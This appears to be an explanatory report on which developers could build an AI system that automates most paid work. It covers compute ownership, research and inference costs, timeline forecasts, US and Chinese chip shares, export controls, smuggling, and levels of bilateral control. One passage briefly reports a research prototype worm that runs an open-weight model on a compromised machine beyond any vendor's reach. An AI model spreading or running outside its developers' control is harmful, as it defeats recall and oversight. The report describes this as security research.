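# Which organisations could build an AI system that automates most labour, and what their concentration in the US and China means for bilateral control

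## What is being counted, and what bilateral control means

A fully automating AI system is one that can do most of the work people now do for pay, at a competitive cost. No organisation has built one. The companies most likely to do so are those that already train general-purpose models, such as the ones behind ChatGPT and Claude, which write software, answer questions and do office tasks with little supervision. Nearly all the companies at or near the leading edge are American or Chinese, and some people infer from this that the US and Chinese governments could control the technology together.

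The inference starts from a count of developers. Published counts range from two to about twenty, depending on the test used to decide which developers qualify. Each count is also a forecast, because nobody can observe which organisations are able to build a system that does not yet exist.

### The milestone and three others close to it

People often use the following terms interchangeably, but the milestones they name differ in range of work, standard of performance and cost.

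| Milestone | Range of work | Standard | Running cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fully automating AI system | Most paid work of any kind | Good enough to replace the worker | Competitive with wages |
| Artificial general intelligence (AGI) | Every mainly non-physical occupation | Better than nine in ten professionals | Up to five times human labour |
| Automated AI research | AI research and development | At least as good as human researchers | No limit |
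| Superintelligence | Nearly everything | Better than people | No limit |

AGI has no settled definition. The table uses the one in the Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026), a survey of AI experts, members of the public and "superforecasters", people with unusually good forecasting records. To qualify, a system must be on sale and must outperform the 90th-percentile professional of 2025 on at least 90% of the economically useful non-physical tasks in each occupation. This definition requires higher-quality work than full automation does, but it covers a narrower range of work and sets a much looser limit on cost. An employer has little reason to replace a bookkeeper with software that costs five times the bookkeeper's salary, so AGI in this sense could exist for years while most people kept their jobs. Conversely, a cheap system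 that did ordinary work to an ordinary standard might replace most workers without ever outperforming a 90th-percentile lawyer.

AI research is only one kind of work. The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, uses the term Superhuman AI Researcher for a system that can take over that research, and Top-Expert-Dominating AI for one that could automate all white-collar work. The commentator Zvi Mowshowitz explains in *Quickly, There's No Time* that discussions tend to conflate the two because a company with a superhuman researcher could set it to building better AI, and the broader system might follow quickly. This loop, in which AI systems do the research that produces better AI systems, is called recursive self-improvement. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) defines the term more loosely, as any process by which AI speeds up the development of later AI, and by that definition it has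 already begun.

Full automation does not require superintelligence, since most jobs do not need the best mind in the field. But a strong model may still not be a usable worker. In *Responding to objections to recursive self-improvement*, the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel (2026) expects superintelligence by 2030 but rejects the idea that a system like GPT-6 can already take over white-collar work. He argues that current models lack basic learning abilities, which limits their productivity.

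Under these definitions, which organisations count as capable depends on the milestone. To automate AI research, a laboratory needs a strong model, good staff and enough chips for its experiments. It doesn't need robots or customers, so a fairly small firm might qualify. Full automation also requires doing thousands of kinds of job at low cost, many of them physical, which favours organisations with large numbers of chips and access to other businesses. If superintelligence arrives through a very fast feedback loop, only one organisation might reach it independently, even if many others were close behind.

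### Five roles that loose counts merge

A list of "AI companies" may mix organisations that own chips, rent chips, train near-frontier models, could build the full system, or could run it at the scale of an economy. Some organisations fill several of these roles.

Ownership here refers to ownership of compute, the computing capacity that developers use to research, train and run AI models. Most compute comes from specialised chips that vary widely in power, so analysts convert fleets of chips into H100-equivalents (H100e). One H100e is the capacity of a single Nvidia H100 chip. According to Epoch AI's *Leading AI companies*, Broadcom shipped roughly 800,000 TPUs, the AI chips that Google designs, in the third quarter of 2026, equivalent to 2 million H100e, or about 2.5 per chip. The largest data-centre owners, or hyperscalers, are Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle.

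The best-known developers rent much of the computing power they use. Dylan Patel, founder of the research firm SemiAnalysis, estimated that about a third of the compute coming online in the year was for OpenAI and Anthropic, some of it built by other companies and rented to them. Epoch AI's estimates of chip users cover what developers "rent or use". Counting the same data centres by owner and by user will therefore produce different lists of organisations.

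Training sets a model's parameters, the numbers that determine how it responds, by repeatedly adjusting them against data. Researchers measure the size of a training run in FLOP, or arithmetic operations. An H100 chip can perform roughly 10¹⁵ of these a second at the precision common in training. At full speed, 100,000 H100s would take about twelve days to perform 10²⁶ operations, but actual runs take longer because they never keep their chips fully busy. A leading model now costs billions of dollars to develop, but having the money does not guarantee success. Meta could afford the attempt but had still not produced a cutting-edge general-purpose model by the second quarter of 2026, according to Second Thoughts' *From Compute Overhang to Compute Crunch* (2026).

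An organisation that trains near-frontier models today may not be able to build a fully automating system later, because it might lack the compute for the next few generations or an idea that nobody has yet had. Being able to build the fully automating system is the role most people have in mind when they ask who "could" build one, and it is the only one of the five roles for which no measurement exists today.

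Running a trained model to do work is called inference, and doing it at the scale of an economy is a separate problem from inventing the model. Jack Clark's *Import AI 467* reports a calculation by Dwarkesh Patel that if a model as good as a human software engineer could run on one H100e, that chip should rent for more than $250,000 a year. That is about fifteen times the spot price when Patel wrote, which implies a price then of about $17,000 a year. On the same assumption, the 2 million H100e in Broadcom's third-quarter shipments could do the work of 2 million engineers, or several times that number if they also ran at night and on weekends. The United States alone has more than 150 million workers. A laboratory could therefore build the system but lack the chips to replace more than a small part of the workforce, in which case the owners of chips would have a large influence on what happened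 next.

Open-weight models further widen the gap between the organisations that can build a model and those that can run it, because anyone can download the trained parameters and run them. Clark describes a prototype computer worm, built by researchers at the University of Toronto and elsewhere, that ran an open-weight model on a single chip in a compromised machine, so no vendor could cut off its access. If a far more capable model were released this way, organisations that could never have trained it could run it, within the limits of their hardware, and neither its developer nor a government could recall every copy.

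### How far off the milestone is

The most widely used measure of progress comes from METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models. For *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks*, Bloom, Broadley and colleagues (2025) timed people with relevant expertise on a set of tasks and gave the same tasks to AI models. They then estimated each model's 50% time horizon, which is the length of task, in human working time, at which the model succeeds half the time. A model with a two-hour horizon may need only minutes for a task that takes a person two hours. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* draws on more than a hundred software tasks and also gives horizons at 80% reliability, which are shorter.

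In March 2025 the 50% horizon was about an hour. It doubled every four months on METR's original plot, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues updated the plot in November with much longer and more open-ended tasks, and found that some capabilities are still improving exponentially (*AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, 2026). If the horizon kept doubling every four months from March 2025, it would reach about 2,000 hours, a working year, after eleven doublings, in November 2028.

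There are good reasons not to read that date as the arrival of full automation. Much paid work has no checkable answer. METR also gave models tasks that depend on judgment. According to Newsroom America's summary, the models designed new AI evaluations, but METR's staff found none of them useful, and the models did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. OpenAI estimates that its agents' success on research tasks needing two to four hours of human work rose from 23% in March 2026 to 46% in October, and on tasks of four to eight hours from 13% to 35%. That puts the 50% horizon for OpenAI's own research somewhere around two to four hours. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, the writer Ramez Naam uses data from OpenAI and Google to argue that the gap between such real-world figures and the extrapolated curves is growing. Even so, OpenAI's success rates at both lengths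 at least doubled in seven months.

Evidence that AI is speeding up AI research also moved forecasts this autumn. For METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), four researchers spent eleven weeks at the company. They estimated that Anthropic was progressing at about twice its historical rate, plausibly anywhere from 1.3 to 3 times, and guessed that AI accounted for perhaps 80% of the acceleration. Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, saying it could help competitors. Mother Jones' *The AI safety community is increasingly freaked out. Should they be?* (2026) reports that some critics also doubt METR can act as a check on a company whose cooperation it depends on. Outsiders therefore have to take the estimate largely on trust. The AI Futures Project's forecasters gave it great weight. They now expect a Superhuman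 AI Researcher in 2027, absent a deliberate slowdown, and put the chance of AI that can automate all white-collar work before 2028 at 35% to 65%. Mowshowitz puts the chance of a superhuman researcher in 2027 at somewhat under 50%.

Dwarkesh Patel (2026), in *The avalanche that hit math is coming for AI development*, expects AI to match the best human AI researchers within a couple of years and the best experts in every field by 2030. Patel bases this on mathematics, where models now solve famous problems once someone else has posed them. Patel argues that AI research also rewards persistence with well-defined problems, because a laboratory can use a training method that works without knowing why it works. Ege Erdil, a researcher at Google DeepMind, has a median date of 2040 for full automation. In a conversation with Patel (2026), in *AI researchers debate what we should do next*, Erdil gave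 about a 20% chance of an intelligence explosion that yields AI more competent than any human expert before 2029. They disagree mainly about whether better AI can keep improving AI on a fixed stock of chips and data for long enough to make perhaps ten years of progress in six months. Erdil thinks the evidence is too thin for much confidence that it can. Test results on existing models cannot settle the disagreement, because it concerns what happens after AI takes over the research.

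The Forecasting Research Institute's panel expects AGI later still. Its median expert gave an 80% chance that most of the panel will agree before 2100 that AGI exists. Assuming they do, the experts' median year was 2050, with a 25% chance by 2039, and the superforecasters' median was 2047. Because those dates assume agreement by 2100, the experts' overall probability for 2050 is closer to 40% than 50%. But the panel answered in April and May 2026, before METR's November reports, and its forecast on one near-term question already looks too cautious. The median expert expected the longest 80% time horizon to be 3.4 hours at the end of 2026, and METR had already put a preview of Anthropic's Mythos model at 3.1 hours before the survey closed.

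Erdil's forecast for "full automation" comes closest to the milestone in question, though it isn't an exact match. The others leave out physical work or set a different standard. The forecasts leave both the late 2020s and the 2050s open, and the date affects which organisations to count. A company that already trains frontier models would very probably build a system that arrives by 2030, but the builder of one that arrives in 2050 may not have been founded yet.

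### Degrees of bilateral control

Bilateral control means limits on AI development that the United States and China agree on and enforce on developers under their jurisdiction. Such an agreement also needs verification, a way for each country to check that the other is complying. Proposals differ greatly in how much they would require of developers.

An incident hotline is the least demanding form of bilateral control. US and Chinese officials would use it to warn each other of an accident, or to explain that a runaway AI system, not their government, was behind a cyberattack before the other side retaliated. Developers might have to report incidents to their own government, but could otherwise work as before.

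Shared standards would require developers in both countries to follow common rules, such as testing models before release or protecting model weights from theft. OpenAI has proposed that governments require laboratories to track and publish indicators of recursive self-improvement, which could become one such rule. A developer could comply without slowing its pace of development.

Limits on pace would take that freedom away, for example by capping the FLOP in a training run or requiring a wait between generations of models. More than a thousand employees of Western AI companies, including the chief executives of Anthropic and Safe Superintelligence, have signed a statement called "Pacing the Frontier", which Clark reprints. The signatories do not ask for a slowdown now, but they ask the US government to support an international effort to develop the tools for pacing, which they say the world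 lacks. They went to a government because, in their view, every company and country is under competitive pressure not to slow down alone.

A halt would stop the development of more capable models altogether, for a fixed period or until developers met agreed conditions. The AI Futures Project's forecasters think the ideal is an industry-wide pause followed by an international agreement. Erdil thinks it is too early to pause, but he agreed with Daniel Kokotajlo, who leads the AI Futures Project, that the United States should stop antagonising China if a global treaty will be necessary.

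The number of developers matters more as the limits get stricter. Two governments can use a hotline however many companies exist, but a halt holds only while it covers every capable developer. If a superhuman AI researcher would lead to full automation within months, a halt that began only at full automation would come too late. Governments would instead have to bind every organisation able to automate AI research, and these may not be the same organisations that could automate most labour. On Erdil's slower path, governments would have years to act.

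The five roles can also be spread across several countries, which complicates jurisdiction. An American company can own a data centre in a third country and rent it to a developer from a fourth, which releases a model that people can run anywhere. The US government could regulate the owner of those chips, but its leverage over the developer would depend on what else that company needed from the United States.

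## What an organisation would need to build and run such a system

A developer needs compute for experiments, final training runs and inference, as well as researchers, data and practice tasks, capital, and strong models of its own that speed up the research. Nobody knows how much of each a system that automates most labour would take. The best guide is what developers spend on today's models. The leading companies spend roughly ten times what the published size of a training run would suggest.

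### Experiments take most of the research compute

Before the final training run, which produces the model a company releases, researchers test ideas at several scales, use existing models to write synthetic training data, and train models that they never release. Denain and Wu (2026), in *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending*, estimated the share of research and development compute spending that went to final runs at three companies. OpenAI spent about $5 billion on this compute in 2024, 9.6% of it on final runs. MiniMax and Z.ai, two much smaller Chinese developers, disclosed their spending when they listed in Hong Kong in January 2026. MiniMax had spent $141 million over a year, 22.6% of it on final runs, and Z.ai $216 million, 12.3% of it on final runs.

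These shares are rough because Denain and Wu had to infer the cost of each run from its size, the rental price of chips and the fraction of their peak speed that the chips probably reached. MiniMax's figure depends heavily on one video model, which might have cost between $5 million and $51 million to train. The shares also measure spending, not computation. Final runs make up a larger share of the computation, because experiments waste more chip time on failed jobs and debugging. Still, all three companies spent more than three-quarters of the money on things other than final runs.

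Experiments cost so much because researchers have many ideas to test, and an idea that works in a small model may fail in a large one, so they have to test at increasing scale. Some of these tests are rehearsals for the final training run. Epoch AI counts these "derisking runs" as experiments in its OpenAI estimate, since they don't produce the released model.

The published size of a training run therefore understates the cost of entry. The largest run known to Epoch AI, for xAI's Grok 4, used about 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP. If H100s work at 30% of their peak training speed and rent for $2 an hour, that run would take about 460 million chip-hours and cost a little over $900 million. If final runs make up a tenth of research compute, as at OpenAI, the whole programme would cost about $9 billion. A smaller final run does not necessarily mean cheaper development. OpenAI trained GPT-5 with less compute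 than GPT-4.5, but Epoch AI points out that data-centre construction continued while training runs grew more slowly, leaving more compute available relative to the size of each run.

A company that follows the leaders might need far fewer experiments, because it can learn from publications and rumours, study how a rival's model behaves, or train on that model's outputs (distillation). Denain and Wu reasoned that followers should therefore put a larger share of their compute into final training runs. MiniMax fits this prediction and Z.ai does not, and three companies are too few to settle the question. The first organisation to build a fully automating system would not have a follower's advantage, because it would have nobody to copy.

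A developer with enough money could rent this compute. A million H100e at $2 an hour would cost $17.5 billion a year and draw a little over a gigawatt of power. According to Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026), a laboratory with that much compute could run dozens of GPT-4-scale training runs at once. But supply is tight. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) reports that rental prices had risen about 30% that year by May, and that Anthropic had agreed to pay up to $15 billion a year for one data centre of about 300,000 H100e and part of another. The five developers with the most compute probably used less than half of the world's supply at the end of 2025. A rich newcomer could in principle outbid other users for some of the rest, though many of those chips are already in use for other tasks, such as choosing advertisements on social media.

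### Researchers, practice tasks and in-house models

Few people have the necessary experience. Epoch AI put the combined staff of the frontier laboratories at around 10,000 in October 2025, and not all of them were researchers. Companies can poach from one another, but high pay evidently does not guarantee an effective team. Mark Zuckerberg offered top researchers enormous pay packages to join Meta. Even so, Second Thoughts identified five companies able to spend billions on a cutting-edge model and counted Meta among the three that were not getting success for their money.

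The cost of data is harder to estimate. In pre-training, the first and broadest stage, a model learns to predict text, and developers use nearly all the data they can get. Ilya Sutskever, who co-founded OpenAI and then Safe Superintelligence, pointed out in an interview with Dwarkesh Patel, *Ilya Sutskever* (2025), that this supply is finite. Developers now rely heavily on a second stage, reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts tasks and training strengthens the behaviour that led to high scores. This stage needs environments, which are practice tasks with a way to grade the result. It also uses a lot of compute, since a model may take thousands of steps before it gets a score.

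Sutskever had heard that every company has a team that builds environments, the practice tasks used to train models. A developer can pay for more environments, but someone has to decide which ones to build. Sutskever suspects that researchers take ideas from public tests, which would help explain why models do better on tests than at work. No developer has published an estimate of how many environments full automation would take. If skills learned in one job carry over poorly to the next, a developer might need good practice tasks for thousands of occupations, including many where experts disagree about what counts as good work.

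The capital required has grown very quickly. Anthropic spent nearly $10 billion on compute and infrastructure in the third quarter of 2026, according to Epoch AI's *Our latest work*, compared with $433 million in the whole of 2023. OpenAI has committed about $50 billion to compute for 2026. In 2025 it divided its compute about evenly between research and inference. If the split were the same this year, about $25 billion would go to research. A company needs customers or investors willing to supply that sum year after year.

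The newest input is the developer's own AI. The value of OpenAI researchers' coding-agent usage, at public prices, was doubling roughly every month when Epoch AI's *Data Insights* reported on it in October 2026. Rivals can rent only the models a leader chooses to sell. According to The Rundown AI, they also need effective workflows, money for repeated runs and enough people to turn the agents' activity into useful experiments. Supervision also uses compute, and OpenAI put this overhead at roughly 20% of the inference compute being monitored.

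It is unclear how large an advantage this gives. METR's estimate that Anthropic was progressing at about twice its historical rate suggests a substantial one. Naam, in *Can a Million AI Agents Create Superintelligence?*, argues that adding agents in parallel mostly increases speed and that the gains on harder problems shrink very quickly, but admits that the experimental data are thin. On the other side, many people credit a large swarm of agents with OpenAI's solution of the Navier–Stokes problem in mathematics.

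### How many workers a million chips could run

A developer that had built the system would still need chips to run it on. The number of AI workers it could run at one time is

AI workers = (chips × useful FLOP per second per chip) ÷ (FLOP per token × tokens per second per worker)

Models process and generate text in tokens, which are words or parts of words. The example below uses values from current models. Most of the ranges come from Epoch AI's October 2025 calculation for GPT-5, and the peak speed comes from Epoch AI's *AI Chip Users Documentation* (2026).

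| Quantity | Assumed value | Plausible range for current models |
|---|---|---|
| Chips | 1 million H100e | Chosen for the example |
| Peak speed of one H100 | 2 × 10¹⁵ FLOP per second | Fixed, at 8-bit precision |
| Share of peak speed that does useful work | 10% | 5% to 30% |
| FLOP per token | 2 × 10¹¹ | 1 × 10¹¹ to 6 × 10¹¹ |
| Tokens per second per worker | 100 | 8 to 280 |

The peak speed is twice the figure for training because chips can run a finished model at lower numerical precision. The FLOP per token is about two for each parameter in use. The last row is the least certain. A person thinking at 380 words a minute gets through about 240,000 tokens in an eight-hour day, or 8 a second. But GPT-5 used between 100,000 and a million tokens on METR tasks that take a person an hour, or 28 to 280 tokens for each second the person would take.

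With these values, each chip does 2 × 10¹⁴ useful operations a second and so produces 1,000 tokens a second, enough for ten workers. A million chips could run 10 million workers at once, less than 7% of the US workforce of more than 150 million. Because software can work nights and weekends, the same chips would supply as many hours over a 168-hour week as 42 million people working 40 hours each, or 28% of the workforce. If the developer kept half of its chips for research, the figure would be 21 million people.

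Because the formula only multiplies and divides, an error of ten in any one assumption changes the answer by ten.

| Assumptions | Workers at one time | Full-time equivalents, running nonstop | Share of 150 million US workers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two of them ten times too favourable | 100,000 | 420,000 | 0.3% |
| One of them ten times too favourable | 1 million | 4.2 million | 3% |
| As stated | 10 million | 42 million | 28% |
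| One of them ten times too unfavourable | 100 million | 420 million | 280% |

Some of these errors are much more likely than others. Chips cannot go from doing useful work at 10% of their peak speed to 100%, because they spend much of their time waiting for data from memory. To produce each token, a chip has to read the model's parameters and a stored record of the information the worker is using, called its context. Epoch AI's *Is a compute crunch coming?* (2026) models this process for the open-weight model Kimi K2.6, with corrections from measured runs of its predecessor. The model could produce 20 billion tokens a second on all the Blackwell chips (Nvidia's newer generation) sold by the end of 2025 if each request contained 8,000 tokens of context, but only 500 million if each contained 128,000. That is about 2,300 and 58 tokens a second per H100e, respectively. A worker handling a long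 project needs a long context, and at 58 tokens a second per H100e, a million H100e could run only about 580,000 workers.

Epoch AI estimated that OpenAI could run 7 million GPT-5 digital workers on the roughly 480,000 H100 equivalents it was using for inference, with a 90% interval from 400,000 to about 300 million workers. That range is too wide to show whether one developer could replace a small part of a national workforce or all of it. The estimate also leaves out physical work, which would need robots as well as chips.

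Inference capacity is growing faster than the count of H100e. In November 2026, Jason Li of Epoch AI estimated that the agent capacity of all AI chips sold to date had grown 4.6 times in a year, while their peak 8-bit arithmetic had grown 2.6 times (Li, *AI inference capacity grew 4.6× in one year*). Li measures agent capacity by estimating how many agent requests a chip can serve at once when each has a long context already in memory. The Russian technology site iXBT reports that the comparison runs from the second quarter of 2025 to the second quarter of 2026, and that the 90% interval for growth in agent capacity is 4.2 to 5.1 times (*Совокупная мощность ИИ-чипов выросла за год в 4,6 раза*, 2026). It attributes most of the difference between the two growth rates to Blackwell chips, which account for 73% of agent capacity but only half of peak arithmetic.

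Two fleets with the same number of H100e can therefore run very different numbers of agents. On Li's index, a GB300, one of the Blackwell chips, has eight times the agent capacity of an older H200, but it counts as only about 2.5 H100e, while the H200 counts as one. A million H100e of GB300s could run about three times as many agents as a million H100e of H200s. The index measures potential, and in a check with the model Kimi K3, a GB300 delivered about half the predicted output. Epoch AI also expects growth to slow, partly because Nvidia's next platform improves on the GB300 by a factor of only about 2.2.

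*Hundreds of millions of AI agents are coming* (Li and Bye, 2026) estimates that chips made from 2025 through 2027 could run enough of today's most capable agents to match the hours of 140 million to 700 million full-time employees. It projects chip production from shipments of high-bandwidth memory, the component that limits it. With a cheaper model, DeepSeek V4 Pro, the same chips could match the hours of 8 billion employees. These figures aren't adjusted for the quality of the work, and delays in building data centres could postpone some of the capacity. If a fully automating system cost ten times as much to run as today's best agents, the range would fall to between 14 million and 70 million, and that capacity would be shared among everyone who owned or rented the chips.

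### Which input would hold a developer back

People who study the industry disagree about which shortage matters most, and the answer affects which organisations belong on a list of possible builders.

Epoch AI's *AI in 2030* argues that AI capabilities advance mainly because developers use more compute for training and inference, with new algorithms and data important but secondary. If that is right, the companies with the largest budgets would be the most likely to build such a system, and an outsider could identify most of them from their data centres.

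Sutskever thinks AI companies are short of ideas. In a November 2025 interview with Dwarkesh Patel, he called 2012 to 2020 an age of research and 2020 to 2025 an age of scaling, when companies could invest at low risk by scaling up a method that already worked. He said they all did the same thing, which left the field with more companies than ideas. He expected another hundredfold increase in scale to improve AI but not transform it, so he thought the field was returning to research, "just with big computers". Training compute for frontier language models has grown about fivefold a year since 2020. At that rate, a hundredfold increase would take just under three years, so developers may soon find out whether he was right.

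Sutskever's best evidence is historical. Researchers trained AlexNet, the image-recognition network that set off the deep-learning boom in 2012, on two graphics chips. No experiment in the 2017 paper that introduced the transformer, the design behind today's language models, used more than 64 chips. Dwarkesh Patel objected that the transformer became standard only because it kept working as people tested it at larger scales. A laboratory with fifty promising ideas needs compute to find out which one is the next transformer. By public estimates, OpenAI was spending more on experiments each year than the $3 billion that Safe Superintelligence had raised. Sutskever replied that large companies spread their research compute over many products and projects, and that Safe Superintelligence had enough to prove its approach. But he conceded that more compute helps to build the very best system, especially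 when everyone is using the same methods.

The spending figures support Patel's side of this exchange. If the leading developers use most of their research compute to test ideas, then their insight depends heavily on compute, and a laboratory with little compute will learn more slowly, though it may still choose better experiments. Epoch AI notes that scarcity pushes smaller laboratories towards risky ideas that save compute, like those of the Chinese developer DeepSeek, whereas a leader loses far more if a gamble fails in a very large training run.

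A third possibility is that models lack the ability to learn on the job. Sutskever argues that people can do so many kinds of work because they keep learning, and that models generalise much worse than people do. Even a superintelligence might start out like a bright, eager 15-year-old who knows little and becomes a programmer or a doctor by doing the work. In November 2026 Epoch AI tested six models on its own staff's tasks, and none met the standard it expects of an employee. The six included Anthropic's Fable 5.2 and OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra, the top two models on Epoch's general index of capabilities. The result is consistent with an inability to learn on the job, but it does not show that the models failed for this reason, and a better model trained in the usual way might pass.

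If learning on the job is the bottleneck, no developer could finish the system in a laboratory. The developer would need employers willing to use an inexperienced system, and enough inference chips to run many copies of it. Dwarkesh Patel suggested that the copies could then pool what they learned in different jobs, which people cannot do. A company with millions of business users would have an advantage that a rival could not quickly match, even if the rival had invented the learning method.

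Sutskever's view leaves the most room for an unexpected developer. A laboratory with a few billion dollars and the right idea might build the system first, even if a count based on chips had missed it. But on the assumptions of the worked example, the laboratory would need about 3.6 million H100e running day and night to match the hours worked by the US workforce, so it would depend on the companies that own the chips.

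## Who owns the chips, and in which country

Five American hyperscalers own most of the world's AI chips. Epoch AI estimates that they held 71% of AI compute at the end of 2025, up from 63% in early 2024. According to Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Owners Explorer* (2026), Google had the equivalent of about 5 million Nvidia H100 chips (H100e), roughly a quarter of the world's total, with almost 4 million of that from its own TPUs. The other four got most of their compute from Nvidia chips. CoreWeave, a cloud company that rents out Nvidia chips, was probably the sixth-largest owner with about 850,000 H100e, and xAI had about 550,000. Chinese companies together held just over 5% of the total, less than any one of the top US hyperscalers.

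These figures assign rented chips to their owners, not to tenants such as OpenAI and Anthropic. The US government could therefore cover more than 70% of the world's AI compute by regulating five companies, although some of their chips are abroad.

### How Epoch AI estimates ownership

Few companies disclose how many chips they own, so Epoch AI uses chip makers' revenue and average prices to estimate how many chips they sold, then allocates the chips to buyers. Google's TPUs and Amazon's Trainium chips are simple to allocate because Epoch AI assumes that both companies kept them.

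Nvidia has many more customers. It has disclosed that hyperscalers account for about half of its data-centre revenue, and financial analysts' estimates for 2024 imply that about 21% came from Microsoft and 11% from Meta. Epoch AI compared these shares with the companies' capital spending and raised Meta's to about 13% for 2025. At 11%, Meta would have spent a shrinking part of its budget on Nvidia chips while rapidly expanding its AI data centres, which Epoch AI considered unlikely.

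Large buyers also get discounts, so they receive more chips than their spending suggests. Suppose hyperscalers make up a fraction *h* of the market and pay a fraction *d* less than everyone else. The number of chips they get per dollar, relative to the market average, is

(1 − *h* × *d*) ÷ (1 − *d*)

With half the market and a discount of 5% to 10%, they get about 3% to 6% more. Epoch AI repeats the calculation many times with different values for the uncertain inputs and reports the median.

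CoreWeave publishes enough about its business to test part of this method. Epoch AI's estimate of CoreWeave's fleet implied revenue of about $4.9 billion in 2025 at typical rental prices, and the company reported $5.1 billion. But roughly a quarter of Nvidia's compute belongs to a group of buyers that Epoch AI cannot break down further, including small cloud companies and "sovereign AI" projects, which governments outside the United States promote but private companies usually own.

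### Why estimates of China's share differ

Published figures for China's share run from about 5% to about 11%, mostly because they count different things.

| What the figure counts | China | United States |
|---|---|---|
| Computing power by nationality of the owner, end of 2025 | Just over 5% | At least 77% |
| The same chips, by electrical power | About 11% | No comparable figure |
| Computing power by the country where the chips ended up, 2022 to mid-2026 | About 10% | 72% |
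| Peak speed of 482 known chip clusters, to 2025 | 10.8% | 77.6% |

The 11% figure comes from Europe 2031's *Compute Forecast*, which measures Epoch AI's ownership data in gigawatts. Chinese companies look larger on this measure because their chips do less computing per unit of electricity. Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger* (2026) describes a Chinese data centre with 81,000 H100e and 170 megawatts of power for computing equipment, or about 480 H100e per megawatt. OpenAI's Stargate site in Abilene, Texas, has about 860. H100e are a better measure than gigawatts of how much AI a country can train or run.

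The gap widens further if the count includes data centres that do other work. By that count, China has 24 gigawatts of operating capacity against 56 in the United States, or more than 40% as much, according to SemiAnalysis figures in Világgazdaság's *Kína elképesztő tempót diktál az AI-versenyben* (2026). Many of those data centres may contain few AI chips.

The 10% figure comes from Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI*, which uses customs records and domestic production data to estimate where chips ended up. It is probably higher than the ownership figure mainly because of smuggling. Epoch AI's estimates imply that Chinese companies had about 1.2 million H100e from legal imports and domestic production by the end of 2025, out of about 22 million worldwide. Adding its median estimate of 660,000 smuggled H100e raises China's share from 5.5% to about 8.5%. The customs figures also cover six more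 months. Banyan Hill's *Chart of the Week*, an investor newsletter that reports the same data, adds that China received 18% of the world's AI chips by number, and that the US share of new computing power rose to 78% in the first half of 2026.

The customs estimates place 82% of AI compute in the United States and China, so the claim that the two countries hold 90% is too high by location. The cluster data come closer to 90%, at 88%. Visuals for Humans' *Compute Power by Geography* calculated the cluster shares from an Epoch AI database, but used only clusters with known locations and speeds. The Federal Reserve (2026) cautions that Chinese figures in Epoch AI's cluster data are a lower bound, because they include only verified systems.

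American and Chinese companies may own about 90% of the chips, as is sometimes claimed. The five hyperscalers, CoreWeave, xAI and Chinese companies held about 83% at the end of 2025, or 86% if smuggled chips are included. The total would reach 90% if smaller American companies owned just under a third of the remaining 14%. Some people who cite the 90% figure may mean something else, such as a share of the compute used to train well-known models. Poleg finds that developers in the two countries account for nearly all of that compute.

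Whether chips are counted by owner or by location could matter in law. ChinaTalk's *No Jensen, Not All Compute is Created Equal* reports that in December 2025 John Moolenaar, who chairs the US House committee on China, proposed capping China's total AI compute at 10% of US capacity. China had about 7% of the US total by ownership at the end of 2025, which would have been under the cap, but it has about 14% by location, which would be over it.

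When a chip's owner is foreign, the host country and the owner's home country also both have a claim to regulate it. *AI supply chain country report* (Liu and Turobov, 2026) records location and owner nationality for every step in the AI supply chain. Swiss companies hold nine positions in the chain, but only one activity takes place in Switzerland. Vietnam hosts four activities, while Vietnamese companies hold one position. Liu and Turobov caution that neither location nor ownership is enough to establish government control. About 18% of the computing power supplied since 2022 went to countries other than the United States and China. If the same share applies to the world's stock at the end of 2025, those countries hosted about 4 million H100e, nearly as much as Google owned, though American companies own part of it.

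### Export controls and the chips that get past them

China's share is small partly because the United States has restricted which chips it can buy. In October 2022 the US Commerce Department introduced export controls on advanced chips, and it tightened them a year later. Nvidia designed weaker chips for Chinese customers, including the H20. The Commerce Department required a licence for the H20 in April 2025 and relented in July, but China then restricted imports of the chip.

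In January 2026 the department began to allow case-by-case sales of the stronger H200, up to half the number sold to American customers. IAPS's *Assessing Outcomes of H200 Exports to China* estimates that this cap would permit about 890,000 chips, with almost three-quarters as much compute as Chinese companies had legally acquired by the end of 2025. Chinese buyers had ordered more than two million H200s by January, according to reports cited by IFP, a Washington think tank. But Beijing has its own reasons to limit imports, and regulators have told new state-funded data-centre projects to use only domestic chips, according to a Reuters report cited in Heffernan's *Sanctions are splitting the AI chip market in two*.

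Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) estimates that smugglers brought 660,000 H100e of chips prohibited by the controls into China through 2025, with a 90% interval from 290,000 to 1.6 million. The median is about a third of China's total compute and slightly more than xAI had at the time. At the top of the range, smuggled chips would make up most of China's AI compute.

Epoch AI estimated the number of smuggled chips from both ends of the trade. For chips leaving legitimate supply chains, it started with the cases in indictments and press investigations, which added up to about 280,000 H100e. Half of that comes from one case, in which US prosecutors accused employees of the server maker Supermicro of diverting $2.5 billion of Nvidia hardware. Epoch AI then discounted allegations that might be false and allowed for undetected smuggling, assuming that investigators and journalists find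 about a quarter of the total, though anything from 10% to 80% is plausible. Its median estimate was 530,000 H100e.

One estimate, that 700,000 chips were on sale inside China, comes from multiplying the number of dealers by the number of chips each might sell in a year, then adding an allowance for buyers who arrange their own imports. Its agreement with the estimate based on Epoch AI's detection rate is encouraging, but both depend on guesses about hidden activity. Epoch AI based its detection rate partly on tax evasion and corporate fraud, and chip smugglers may be easier or harder to catch than people who commit those crimes.

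Trade records provide separate evidence of smuggling. Juniewicz's *Trade data consistent with $3B of chips smuggled to China via Malaysia* found that China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia in 2024 and 2025, while Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion of exports to China. If the $3.2 billion difference was spent on the same mix of chips as in the Supermicro case, about 180,000 H100e reached China through Malaysia alone.

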